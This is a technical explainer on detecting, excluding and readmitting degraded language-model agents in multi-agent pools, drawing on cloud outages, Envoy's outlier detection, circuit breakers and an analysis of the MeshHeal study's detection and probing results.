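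AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database in which servers excluded themselves. Each storage server regularly requested its data assignments from a metadata service. A server that got no reply in time stopped accepting customers' requests and retried. After a brief network fault, many servers sent requests at once, and their retries kept the metadata service overloaded. Healthy servers that the fault had not affected then failed their routine checks and withdrew as well. The error rate settled at about 55%. AWS could not add capacity until it paused requests to the metadata service, nearly three hours after the fault began.

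*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even closer parallel at a large gaming platform. A cluster manager put any worker that missed a heartbeat to sleep and woke an idle one. Waking a worker took longer than putting one to sleep. When some workers crashed, the others became overloaded and missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep before their replacements were ready. The replacements were then overloaded too, and the cycle continued even after the crashed workers had recovered.

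Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose delaying each exclusion until the replacement is working. The delay must exceed the time needed to wake a worker plus the heartbeat timeout. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the manager waits more than 70 seconds. If no idle worker exists, the manager leaves the suspected worker in service. They prove that the method works in a simplified model but don't report a trial on the platform. A degraded agent would keep giving bad answers during the delay, so the coordinator would need to review its output.

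A fault in the monitoring can also cause a system to exclude healthy machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), health checks for its network load balancers began failing on healthy machines in October 2025. The checks came from newly launched machines whose network settings were not yet complete. Results alternated between failure and success, which increased the load on the checking system and triggered automatic failovers that removed healthy capacity. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off automatic failover. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

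### Has this happened to language-model agents?

Experiments have shown metastable overload in the servers that run language-model agents, but not the full exclusion loop. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a server and raised the arrival rate for ten minutes. After a 33% increase, the server recovered within twenty minutes. After a 100% increase, it stayed slow for the remaining hour of the run, although arrivals had returned to normal. Sessions that arrived in that hour produced 17 useful completions an hour, compared with 138 without the surge.

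The cache explains why the server did not recover. Slow sessions stay open longer, so more of them compete for cache space. The server then discards text it will need again, and reprocessing it slows every session further. When Lu and colleagues ended the extra sessions in a related test, service recovered within two minutes.

Excluding one of six agents similarly raises the load on the rest by 20%, excluding two raises it by 50%, and excluding three raises it by 100%. The experiment also shows that utilisation can be a poor guide to spare capacity, because before the surge the server was using only a twelfth of its maximum throughput for processing prompts.

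Huang and Liu found the same pattern in 12 pairs of runs with identical base traffic, where one run in each pair also had a five-minute burst. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst remained degraded to the end. In two pairs both runs degraded, and in one neither did. Limiting new sessions restored only one of seven matched runs that had collapsed, whereas pausing sessions already in progress restored all seven within minutes. If exclusions have overloaded a pool, the coordinator may therefore have to pause some of the work in progress as well as readmit the agents.

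Retries can have the same effect without any cache problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, overloaded a server for 107 seconds and then sent new calls at 60% of its capacity. Without retries, service recovered in eight to nine minutes. With up to three retries per call and no cancellation of abandoned work, the server delivered no results for calls made in the next twelve minutes. Three retries on top of the first attempt can turn a load of 60% into 240%. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service.

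A coordinator that asks a second agent whenever a judge rejects an answer creates a similar load. The lenient judge from earlier rejects 19% of a healthy agent's answers. These extra calls would raise six agents from 75% use to 89%. Excluding one agent would then push the others to 107%.

None of these three experiments measured answer quality or had a coordinator that excluded agents. Overload may make agents look degraded and so lead to more exclusions, but this is an inference from the cloud incidents. It is plausible because time limits cut reasoning short, and Claude Code's work got worse when Anthropic reduced its reasoning effort. Operators can model the risk in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and service emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software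 Systems* (2025) uses a model of retries to work out which settings allow a failure and how long recovery takes. A similar model could include a rule for excluding agents.

### Envoy's limits on ejection

Envoy is a proxy that distributes requests across servers, which it calls hosts. In Envoy's official documentation, *Outlier detection* explains how the proxy ejects, or removes, failing hosts.

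1. Envoy identifies an outlier, for example a host that returns several server errors in a row or succeeds much less often than the others.
2. It checks what share of the hosts it has already ejected. If the share is above a cap, the host stays in service.
3. Otherwise it ejects the host for a base time multiplied by the number of ejections in a row, up to a maximum.
4. When the time is up, the host returns automatically. The multiplier falls by one at every later check that finds the host healthy.

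The default settings come from Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* and, for the last row, Envoy's *Panic threshold*.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Server errors in a row before ejection | 5 |
| Lowest acceptable success rate | 1.9 standard deviations below the hosts' mean |
| Data needed to compare success rates | At least 5 hosts with 100 requests each in 10 seconds |
| Largest share of hosts ejected | 10% |
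| First ejection | 30 seconds |
| Longest ejection | 300 seconds |
| Panic threshold | 50% of hosts available |

Ejection time grows each time a host is ejected, so a single false alarm excludes a healthy host only briefly, while a host that keeps failing stays out longer. A coordinator for language-model agents would need longer ejection times, since an agent may handle only one or two queries in 30 seconds.

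The 10% cap is meant for larger pools. One of six agents is 17% of the pool, so Envoy would apparently eject none of them unless the operator raised the cap or switched on an option that always allows one ejection. The cap should depend on spare capacity. At 75% use, losing 25% of the agents would leave the rest with no spare capacity, so a cap of 20% would suit the six-agent pool.

If the percentage of available hosts falls below a threshold, Envoy ignores their health status and sends requests either to all hosts or to none, depending on the operator's choice. This panic mode is designed to stop failures from cascading as the load on the remaining hosts increases. The six agents are overloaded once only four remain, so the default threshold of 50% would be too low for them. A threshold of 75% would switch on panic mode at that point.

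In small pools, Envoy's comparison with the mean can keep degraded agents in service and eject healthy ones. If one of six agents falls to 55% and the others stay at 85%, the limit is about 59% and Envoy ejects the degraded agent. If two fall to 55%, they lower the mean and widen the spread, so the limit drops to about 48% and both stay in service. The limit also moves closer to the mean when all agents perform alike. If six equally good agents differ only by chance, the worst of them falls below the limit in about one check out of ten. A coordinator should therefore also require a minimum gap in accuracy before it excludes an agent.

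By default, Envoy counts only technical errors, so it would count a fluent wrong answer as a success. An operator can define other responses as errors, so a judge placed in front of the agent could mark bad answers. The rule of five errors in a row would still be slow, because an agent with 55% accuracy takes about 97 answers on average to give five wrong ones in a row, compared with about 27 for the cumulative-sum test.

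### Milder steps than exclusion

The coordinator can send a suspect agent less work instead of excluding it. In the pool at 75% use, halving the suspect's share raises the other five agents to 82.5% use and their average time in the system from 4 service times to 5.7, compared with 10 under full exclusion. If the agent is healthy, halving its share loses about 11 useful answers out of 600 queries by the earlier measure, while full exclusion loses 66. Halving the share is worthwhile if the probability that the agent has fallen to 55% is above 72%, but full exclusion would not be worthwhile at any probability.

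Envoy has a similar intermediate state, in which a degraded host receives requests only when there are too few healthy hosts. The host has to report its own condition by adding a marker to its response. An agent with a gray failure usually can't do that, so a separate checker would have to add the marker.

Extra review keeps the agent at work while protecting its users. In *MeshHeal*, a "watched" agent receives its usual tasks, and two reviewers examine everything it produces. They score each output separately, exchange explanations and score it again, which takes at least four more model calls per output. If each call takes a tenth as much work as an answer, reviewing one of the six agents raises the pool's average use from 75% to 80%. If each call takes as much work as an answer, average use rises to 125%, and excluding the agent would have put less load on the pool.

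If a fault affects only some tasks, the agent should be excluded from only those tasks. Suppose a broken search tool lowers an agent's accuracy from 85% to 55% on a fifth of its queries. The coordinator can swap those queries for other agents' queries, so nobody's load changes. Scoring each type of task separately also reveals the fault sooner. The agent's overall accuracy drops by only six points, which the cumulative-sum test would take about 540 answers to detect. With separate scores, the test needs about 27 search answers, or 135 answers in all. Chen and colleagues' detector accounts for the type of task, but their system then excludes the agent from all work.

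### When all agents degrade together

If a shared backend fault lowers all six agents' success rates to 55%, none is an outlier, so Envoy's success-rate rule and *MeshHeal*'s peer comparison would both leave them in service. Only a fixed standard, such as questions with known answers, would reveal the decline.

If all agents are equally degraded, a coordinator with a fixed standard might exclude every one of them, or as many as its cap allows. Removing one of six such agents leaves accuracy at 55% and increases the load on the others to 90%. In the decision rule, *D* should therefore count only the answers that the available substitutes would get right. If the substitutes are no better than the suspect, *D* is zero and exclusion is never worthwhile.

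Several alarms at once usually have a common cause. If each agent had a 1% chance of degrading independently in a given week, two or more of six agents would degrade in the same week about once in 700 weeks. A fault in a shared backend, a faulty judge or a change in the queries is more likely. The coordinator should stop excluding agents while it tests the judge and the backend, much as AWS switched off automatic failover in 2025.

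If the agents really are degraded, the work has to go to a reserve that doesn't share their fault, such as a model from another provider. Envoy lets operators arrange hosts in priority levels for this purpose. When half the hosts in the main group are healthy, that group keeps 70% of the traffic and a healthy reserve gets 30%. When none are healthy, the reserve gets all the traffic, so it must be large enough to carry it. Envoy doesn't use panic mode as long as the two groups together have enough healthy hosts.

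Without a reserve, the system can only continue with poor answers, refuse queries or hand them to people. Voting hardly helps, because a majority vote of three independent agents that are each 55% accurate is right only 57% of the time. Envoy's documentation suggests sending requests to no hosts if a service tends to fail completely, and to all hosts if some requests usually still succeed. Degraded agents fit the second description, since more than half of their answers are right. However, users can't tell which answers are right, so refusing is safer where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

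## How does an excluded agent get its work back?

An excluded agent gives no answers, so ordinary work can't show whether it has recovered or was healthy all along. In the six-agent pool, the cumulative-sum test with a threshold of ln 1,000 wrongly flags a healthy agent about once in 9,000 answers. If excluded agents could never return, the pool would lose a healthy agent about every 9,000 tasks and have none left after about 54,000, even if no agent ever degraded.

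### Why a bad record lasts

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. A learner who underrates an option stops trying it and so doesn't discover the mistake, whereas one who overrates an option keeps trying it and finds out. They also warn that protecting against this effect by giving more chances to options that seem poor means staying longer with some that really are poor.

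Sending the suspect less work, instead of none, weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. On average, ten new payoffs bring a first average of +1 down to about 0.17, while one new payoff brings a first average of −1 up only to about −0.67. The bias fades as observations accumulate. A coordinator can avoid carrying it over by basing readmission only on answers the agent gave after its exclusion.

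*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) describes a system that revises its own software for understanding videos, and gives a formula for how often one bad trial makes the system permanently lose a useful change. Suppose a change is worth 0.65 percentage points, tr results vary with a standard deviation of 1.65 points, and the comparison overrates the existing version by 1.01 points. If the system reconsiders only 7.6% of rejected changes, it permanently loses this one about 54% of the time. The 12 relevant runs fit the formula but are too few to confirm it.

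Some designs keep collecting evidence about an agent after reducing its influence. In *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for agents that debate, a flagged agent loses weight in the final answer and has a three-task cooldown. It regains influence through later proposals that are good enough and raise no flag. Debating agents all answer the same question, so this evidence needs no extra calls. A router that picks one model per query has to retry an excluded model to get new evidence about it. The sliding-window router in *Ballad* (2026) must retry any model it has not chosen in the last *W* rounds, and Taberner-Miller's staleness bonus has a similar purpose. With a window of 200 rounds and no other trials of the excluded model, five retries would take about 1,000 rounds.

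### The circuit breaker

Cloud software often uses a circuit breaker, a component between an application and a service it calls, to exclude a failing service and later bring it back. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the design. As in an electrical circuit, a closed breaker lets requests through and an open one blocks them. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states.

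1. Closed: requests reach the service, and the breaker counts failures. If too many occur within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer.
2. Open: the breaker rejects every request immediately. A coordinator would send these requests to other agents. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
3. Half-open: the breaker lets a few requests through. After a set number of successes in a row, it closes and resets its failure count. A single failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

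Agent software uses such breakers. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, includes one for each model provider. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes another in Agentforce, the company's agent platform. If at least 40% of OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, Agentforce sends all of it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. Like Envoy's default rules, this breaker responds only to technical failures.

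Microsoft (2025) documents a breaker for developers. As with Envoy, an operator can make it count low scores from a judge as failures, but the other settings would need changing too. By default, the breaker checks the failure rate only after at least 100 calls in 30 seconds, a minimum that an agent handling two queries in that time would never reach. It also stays open for only five seconds.

### One good answer proves little

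The sample code in the 2014 article closes the breaker after one successful call. That works for a service that either replies or times out, but an agent with 55% accuracy passes this test more than half the time.

If the coordinator sends an excluded agent one probe every ten tasks and requires five right answers, the agent returns after 50 tasks at the earliest. Even a healthy agent gets 15% wrong, however, so the wait also depends on whether the right answers must be consecutive. If the coordinator requires *k* right answers in a row from an agent with accuracy *a*, the average number of probes is (1 − *a*^*k*)/(*a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)).

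| Requirement | Tasks until a recovered agent returns | Tasks until an agent still at 55% returns |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 12 | 18 |
| Five right answers in total | 59 | 91 |
| Five in a row | 84 | 419 |
| Ten in a row | 272 | 8,750 |

Requiring five right answers in total is almost useless, because the degraded agent reaches five only about 30 tasks after the recovered one. Requiring five in a row is a better test, though an agent with a lasting fault would still eventually pass it. Requiring ten in a row keeps the degraded agent out for a long time but more than triples the recovered agent's delay. Scores that carry more information than right or wrong can shorten the wait. Chen and colleagues, who probe at a similar rate but use graded reviews, measured delays of about 45 tasks.

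### How often to probe

If the agent is still 30 points less accurate than the others, one unprotected probe per ten tasks lowers the system's accuracy by 3 points. Letting the agent keep its usual sixth of the queries would have lowered it by 5 points, so unprotected probing loses more than half of the accuracy that exclusion gained. The coordinator can prevent this by also giving each probe task to a healthy agent, as it does with a suspect's queries. This takes one extra call per ten tasks, but the excluded agent has time to handle it, so the load on the others doesn't increase.

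More frequent probes bring a recovered agent back sooner but waste more calls while it is still degraded. Let *q* be the number of probes per task, *c* the cost of each, *L* the number of tasks for which the agent stays degraded after exclusion, *k* the number of probes it needs once it has recovered, and *e* the loss per task from working without it. The part of the cost that depends on the probe rate is

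*q* × *c* × *L* + *e* × *k*/*q*,

which is smallest when *q* = √(*e* × *k*/(*c* × *L*)).

The table assumes duplicated probes, five right answers in a row (*k* = 8.4) and an operator who would accept 100 extra calls to save one useful answer. As in the earlier calculation of false exclusions, an answer is useful if it is right and on time. Excluding one of six healthy agents loses about 0.003 useful answers per task at 60% use, 0.01 at 65% and 0.03 at 70%.

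| Time the agent stays degraded | Best interval at 60% use | At 65% use | At 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks | 16 tasks | 9 tasks | 5 tasks |
| 6,000 tasks | 50 tasks | 27 tasks | 15 tasks |

A pool should therefore probe more often when it is busy and less often when its agents recover slowly. In this example, each unprotected probe loses an average of 0.3 right answers, 30 times the loss from a duplicate. Using unprotected probes would lengthen the best interval between probes from 16 tasks to about 87 for a 600-task fault at 60% use.

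The formula doesn't account for readmitting an agent that is still failing. An agent that is still only 55% accurate gets five probes right in a row after about 42 probes on average. With one probe every five tasks, this happens after about 210 tasks, well before a 600-task fault ends. A coordinator that probes this often should require more than five correct answers in a row.

The coordinator also doesn't need a timetable for probes when it knows the cause of the failure. If a provider has to reverse a change, probes sent before the reversal are wasted, so the coordinator should probe as soon as the provider announces the reversal. Microsoft recommends a manual reset for services whose recovery time varies widely.

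### What to use as a probe

A live probe is an ordinary task that doubles as a health check, which is how TChannel's *Circuit Breaking* defines a probe. It tests the agent on the work it would get after readmission, but a user may receive a faulty answer. Chen and colleagues reduce that risk through review. An agent becomes eligible for a probe ten tasks after its exclusion or last probe, and a neighbour then sends it the next task that matches its abilities. Two reviewers examine the output and replace it if their final score is too low. This takes at least four review calls.

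Giving the excluded agent a duplicate of a healthy agent's task protects the user and adds only one call, but the coordinator still has to score the excluded agent's answer. Agreement with the healthy agent is a weak measure of accuracy. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, errors are independent, and the healthy agent is right 85% of the time. A recovered agent that is also right 85% of the time will agree with it on 74.5% of questions, and an agent that is right 55% of the time will agree on 53.5%, so a 30-point gap in accuracy becomes a 21-point gap in agreement. As with any backup copy, the excluded agent must not act on the outside world.

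Test questions with known answers need neither a user nor a judge, and the coordinator can send the excluded agent 20 at once instead of waiting for suitable work. The hard part is writing questions that measure the right thing. *ProbeAgent* (2026) turns benchmark tasks into diagnostic tests. It accepts each test only after trying it with a reference solution and a null control, which is an attempt that should fail. A separate agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. *ProbeAgent* then checks whether the error it found recurs in new tasks.

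Even a sound test may not represent an agent's real work:

- A test with the usual mix of tasks may include too few of the affected kind. If a fifth of an agent's queries need a search, 20 questions include only four searches.
- Repeating the tasks that the agent failed makes the test too hard. Some of them would have defeated a healthy agent too, so a recovered agent may score below its usual 85%.
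- An excluded agent is idle. If its server gives poor answers only under heavy load, it will pass every question and degrade again when its work returns. Occasional live probes and duplicates have the same blind spot.

An excluded agent can reasonably start with test questions, where failures harm nobody, and move on to duplicated tasks once it passes. It can then take on live work a little at a time.

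### Repeated switching

An agent that passes its probes and then fails in ordinary work may move in and out of service many times, which engineers call flapping. Each move disrupts conversations and shifts load to or from the other agents. An agent whose accuracy is close to the limit can flap even if nothing about it has changed.

Suppose the coordinator judges an agent on batches of 20 answers, excludes it if fewer than 15 are right and readmits it if at least 15 are. An agent with a steady accuracy of 75% scores below 15 in 38% of batches, so it changes status about every two batches. If the coordinator instead excludes it at 11 or fewer and readmits it at 17 or more, it changes status about every 14 batches. The higher readmission threshold also delays the return of agents that have recovered. An agent with 85% accuracy scores at least 17 in 65% of batches, compared with at least 15 in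 93%.

Chen and colleagues score each agent on how far it falls short of its peers, relative to the normal variation between healthy agents. An agent that scores 2.0 or more twice in a row is excluded. It returns as a watched agent after one score below 2.0, and to normal status after a later score below 1.2. An agent scoring near 2.0 could still alternate between excluded and watched, but the reviews would catch many of its bad answers.

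Returning work gradually helps with faults that appear only under load and gives a recovering service time to warm up. Bholani proposes a breaker that sends one probe and then restores a tool's place in the routing over several successful calls. Bholani's experiments did not include this part of the design.

Returning work gradually reduces wrong answers mainly when scores arrive late. With prompt scores, an agent still at 55% adds about eight wrong answers before the cumulative-sum test excludes it again, however slowly its work returns. If scores take 100 tasks to arrive, an agent with a full share gives about 17 answers in the meantime and one with a quarter share gives about four, which avoids roughly four wrong answers. But 20 answers at a quarter share take 480 tasks, and 20 more at half share take another 240. Those stages could delay full service far longer than the probes did.

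### Longer waits after each relapse

Agentforce's breaker uses a fixed wait, which Salesforce says avoids "flip-flopping" when a provider has only partly recovered. Microsoft suggests starting with a few seconds and moving to minutes if the fault persists, and Envoy also lengthens its ejections. Lengthening the wait reduces the number of wrong answers when a fault lasts. Suppose an agent stays at 55% for 10,000 tasks, returns without a test after each wait and takes 163 tasks to exclude again. With a fixed wait of 100 tasks, it returns 38 times and adds about 300 wrong answers. If the wait doubles each time, it returns six times and adds about 50.

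The same rule excludes an agent with several short, unrelated faults for longer than necessary. Suppose the agent has four faults, thousands of tasks apart, and each clears within 100 tasks of exclusion. Doubling gives waits of 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, or 1,500 in all, when four waits of 100 would have been enough. At 70% use, the system loses about 36 useful answers over the 1,100 unnecessary tasks of exclusion.

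Language models seem to check a teammate more closely after two failures in a row than after two failures far apart. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), three copies of a model played a series of games with a scripted partner. Checking a puzzle cost a coin, and acting on a wrong answer could eliminate a player. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, about the same as after one failure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%.

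The models were also slow to trust a partner again after a mistake. Opus made 4.9 checks per game without any memory of earlier games and 1.3 with a partner that was always right. If the partner failed once, in the first game, Opus averaged 2.1 checks over the later, error-free games. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as often as it would have checked an unfamiliar partner. There were only ten runs per failure pattern, and the models chose which partners to check, not which to exclude. Still, a manager agent that uses its own judgement to decide on readmission may keep a recovered agent excluded for a long time because of an old fault.

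A coordinator with fixed rules can distinguish a relapse from a new fault by its timing and cause. It could lengthen the wait only if the agent fails in the same way within, say, 500 tasks of its return, and otherwise reset it to 100. A fault that came back every 600 tasks would never trigger the longer waits, so the coordinator would also need to count exclusions over a much longer period.

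## How well does a system work that reviews, excludes and readmits?

MeshHeal, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, handles the whole process from reviewing answers to readmitting recovered agents. It has no central coordinator. Each agent consists of a language model and a controller, a program that applies fixed rules and exchanges messages with neighbouring agents. Every task needs two abilities, such as calculation and reasoning about figures, and no agent has both. A task arrives at a random agent, whose model identifies the abilities the task needs. That agent does the part it is suited to and passes the task to the nearest agent with the missing ability.

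### Reviewing every output

Before the system uses a partial result or a final answer, a neighbour with the same ability reviews it. The reviewer's model scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls, and the controller takes the median. If the median is 0.40 or less, a committee of two reviewers scores the output twice, and the average of their second scores is the final score. Committees also score the output of watched agents and probes this way.

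Disagreement among the first three scores can also trigger a committee, but only if their standard deviation is at least 0.55. This can hardly ever happen, because the largest possible standard deviation for three scores between 0 and 1 is 0.577. Even scores of 1, 1 and 0.05 would not trigger a committee under this rule.

If the committee's score is 0.40 or less, the system replaces the output, a step called takeover. Each reviewer writes a correction, and one reviewer merges the two corrections. Nobody reviews the replacement, and the low score stays on the record of the agent that wrote the original.

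The process takes at least nine calls per task, even if nothing goes wrong: one to identify the abilities, two to do the work and six to score it. The average was 12.4 calls when all agents were healthy.

### Comparing an agent with its peers

One low score doesn't change an agent's status. The controller keeps a separate record for each combination of task type and ability, and updates it after every review.

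1. It averages the recent scores of neighbours in normal standing that have done the same type of task with the same ability. This is the normal level.
2. It subtracts the agent's new score from the normal level to get the agent's shortfall.
3. It averages the agent's last eight shortfalls. Three are enough to start with.
4. It collects the same averages for the normal neighbours on that task type, across all abilities, and finds their median *m* and their 25th percentile *p*₂₅.
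5. It calculates *z* = (average shortfall − *m*)/max(*m* − *p*₂₅, 0.10).

The denominator measures how much healthy agents usually differ, so the same limits can work for models with steady or erratic scores. It uses the lower half of the range because a degraded agent that is still in normal standing would widen the upper half. The minimum of 0.10 keeps trivial differences from counting as faults when healthy agents have nearly the same scores.

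Under the limits given earlier, the system starts watching an agent when its *z* reaches 1.2 and excludes it after two updates in a row at 2.0 or more. The table uses invented scores to work through one update for an agent that reasons about figures in geometry problems.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Recent average scores of two peers | 0.90 and 0.86 |
| Normal level | 0.88 |
| The agent's new score | 0.10 |
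| New shortfall | 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78 |
| Seven earlier shortfalls | One of 0.76 and six that add up to zero |
| Average of the eight | 1.54/8 = 0.19 |
| Neighbours' average shortfalls | −0.04, −0.02, 0.00, 0.01, 0.03 |
| *m* − *p*₂₅ | 0.00 − (−0.02) = 0.02, raised to 0.10 |
| *z* | 0.19/0.10 = 1.9 |

The agent moves to watched status but keeps its work. A third bad geometry answer in a row would raise *z* to about 2.9, and a fourth would raise it to about 3.9 and exclude the agent. If the healthy agents had differed by 0.20 instead of 0.02, *z* would have been just under 1.0 and the agent would have stayed in normal standing.

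### Why the researchers swapped models

Many studies give agents different abilities through the system prompt, the standing instructions to a model. Chen and colleagues used BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, to test whether this works. They told five models that they were unreliable at certain abilities and compared the results with those from prompts without that statement. If the prompts had worked, accuracy would have fallen on those abilities and stayed the same on the rest.

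The gap between the two groups of abilities widened by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, fell only from 86.9% to 83.1% on the abilities where it was supposed to be unreliable. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on such abilities fell much further, from 49.4% to 21.9%, but it also fell from 55.8% to 34.2% on the abilities the model was supposed to have.

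Final accuracy is a poor check on a router's choices when every agent can do every job, because a wrong choice may not affect the answer. In one test of Symphony-Coord by Guan and colleagues, for example, the router learned to prefer some of the five candidates, but all five were the same DeepSeek model with different prompts.

In MeshHeal's tests, an agent's abilities depend on which model it calls. A healthy agent calls GPT-OSS-120B for tasks that need its own abilities and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, for any others. To degrade an agent, the researchers switch all its calls to the small model, including those for reviewing other agents. The agent still replies in the right format, so this is a gray failure. The researchers know exactly when it starts and ends because they control the switch.

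### Accuracy and cost

The main test used six agents, three for each of the two abilities in a task. After 252 tasks, the researchers degraded two agents, A3 and A5, for the next 252. They repeated this with five samples of tasks from each of three benchmarks: BBH, MATH (mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The five other systems had the same tasks, models and faults. In the one built on AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, A3 was the mandatory manager.

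| System | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony-Coord | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

MeshHeal was the most accurate system during the fault and used less than half as many tokens as Symphony-Coord, which runs three plans in parallel and takes a vote. About three-quarters of its accuracy lead over Symphony-Coord came from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 81.4% against 74.2%. On BBH and MATH it was about one point ahead each.

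On MMLU-Pro, MeshHeal's accuracy rose by four points after the two agents degraded. The questions were different before and after the degradation, which may explain part of the rise, although Symphony-Coord's accuracy fell on the same questions. The increase in committee reviews may also have corrected some of the healthy agents' mistakes.

When no agent had degraded, MeshHeal still used 51,000 tokens per task, compared with 15,000 for AutoGen, and was 4.4 points more accurate. An operator whose agents rarely degrade would be using the extra tokens mostly for that smaller gain in accuracy.

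The comparison also puts some competing systems at a greater disadvantage than others. AutoGen had a degraded manager on every task. Li and colleagues designed the reputation system in RAPS to secure open networks, and Lee and colleagues designed Self-Anchored Consensus for unreliable or hostile agents answering a single question. Neither was designed to handle a lasting decline in one agent.

### How quickly agents left and returned

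In a second experiment, the two agents degraded and recovered at different times. The experiment had five phases of 126 MATH problems each and again used five samples of tasks.

| Phase | MeshHeal | Symphony-Coord | RAPS | AgentNet | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All healthy | 83.3% | 81.0% | 72.2% | 79.4% | 62.7% |
| A5 degraded | 77.8% | 78.6% | 49.2% | 57.9% | 65.9% |
| A3 and A5 degraded | 77.0% | 72.2% | 40.5% | 45.2% | 18.3% |
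| Only A3 degraded | 84.1% | 84.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 13.5% |
| Both recovered | 85.7% | 87.3% | 52.4% | 56.3% | 77.0% |

On average, Symphony-Coord solved one more problem than MeshHeal when only A5 was degraded and two more after both agents had recovered. MeshHeal solved about six more when both were degraded. Over all four phases after the first fault, MeshHeal averaged 81.2% and Symphony-Coord 80.6%, so the main difference on these problems was token use. MeshHeal used 49,000 tokens per task and Symphony-Coord used 105,000.

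AutoGen depended heavily on its manager, A3. Its accuracy was 65.9% when only the worker was degraded, 13.5% when only the manager was, and 77.0% after both had recovered. RAPS and AgentNet, however, did not regain their earlier accuracy after the repairs, possibly because the repaired agents' bad records persisted.

MeshHeal excluded both degraded agents in all five runs and sent them only probes until they recovered. None of the other systems fully excluded either agent.

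| | A5 | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 8.0 tasks (2–16) | 12.4 tasks (6–22) |
| Readmission delay | 46.0 tasks (30–63) | 45.0 tasks (42–51) |

In one run, agent A5 degraded at task 127, became watched at task 129 and was excluded from ordinary work at task 132. Its strong model came back at task 379, but A5 did not become watched again until task 422 and returned to normal standing at task 430. Recovery to normal standing took 51 tasks, and A5 spent 43 of them waiting for probes to lift the exclusion, because probes come at least ten tasks apart.

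The short detection delays are hard to derive from the published rules. If three agents share each ability evenly, A5 works on a third of the tasks, so it produces fewer than three outputs in eight tasks. By the time of the fault, it would have about six good scores on record for each of seven MATH subjects. One very bad score among six good ones raises *z* to only about 1.2, and three outputs will often fall in three different subjects. It should usually take longer for *z* to exceed 2.0 on two updates in a row.

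The probes raise the same problem. Under the published rules, a single update below 2.0 in any subject ends the exclusion. A failed probe in a subject where A5 still had a good record should therefore have let it back in while it was degraded, but this never happened. The software may discount old scores in a way the rules leave out, and anyone who wants to copy the detector would first need to find out whether it does.

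### Peer comparison against simpler detectors

Chen and colleagues also compared their detector with a fixed threshold and a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, both of which looked only at an agent's own scores. They ran the comparison on BBH with two pairs of models, each made up of a strong model and a weak one: GPT-OSS-120B with Google's Gemma-3-4B, and Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.2-1B.

| Detector | First pair: degraded agents missed | First pair: healthy agents excluded | Second pair: degraded agents missed | Second pair: healthy agents excluded |
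|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| CUSUM | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Peer comparison | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The fixed threshold worked perfectly with one pair of models and excluded every healthy agent with the other pair. This is good evidence that review scores from different models are on different scales. The peer comparison avoided this problem because its baseline came from agents doing the same work.

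The result is weaker evidence against CUSUM. The paper doesn't give either rival detector's settings, and CUSUM depends heavily on a correct baseline. The peer detector also differs from CUSUM in both the scores it receives and how it adds them up, so a CUSUM test on the shortfalls might have done just as well, with fewer false alarms than a window of eight.

The counts are also small. If each comes from a single run, the peer detector wrongly excluded none of eight healthy agents, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-exclusion rate of up to 31% per agent per run.

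### Did the reviewers catch and repair mistakes?

In an audit of the reviews, healthy agents' outputs scored 0.89 on average and degraded agents' outputs 0.08. The first reviewer flagged 90% of outputs from degraded agents and 5.3% of those from healthy ones. After the committee reconsidered, the figures were 88% and 4.4%. The audit labelled each output by the agent's condition and didn't check whether the output was right, so some flagged outputs from healthy agents may have been wrong.

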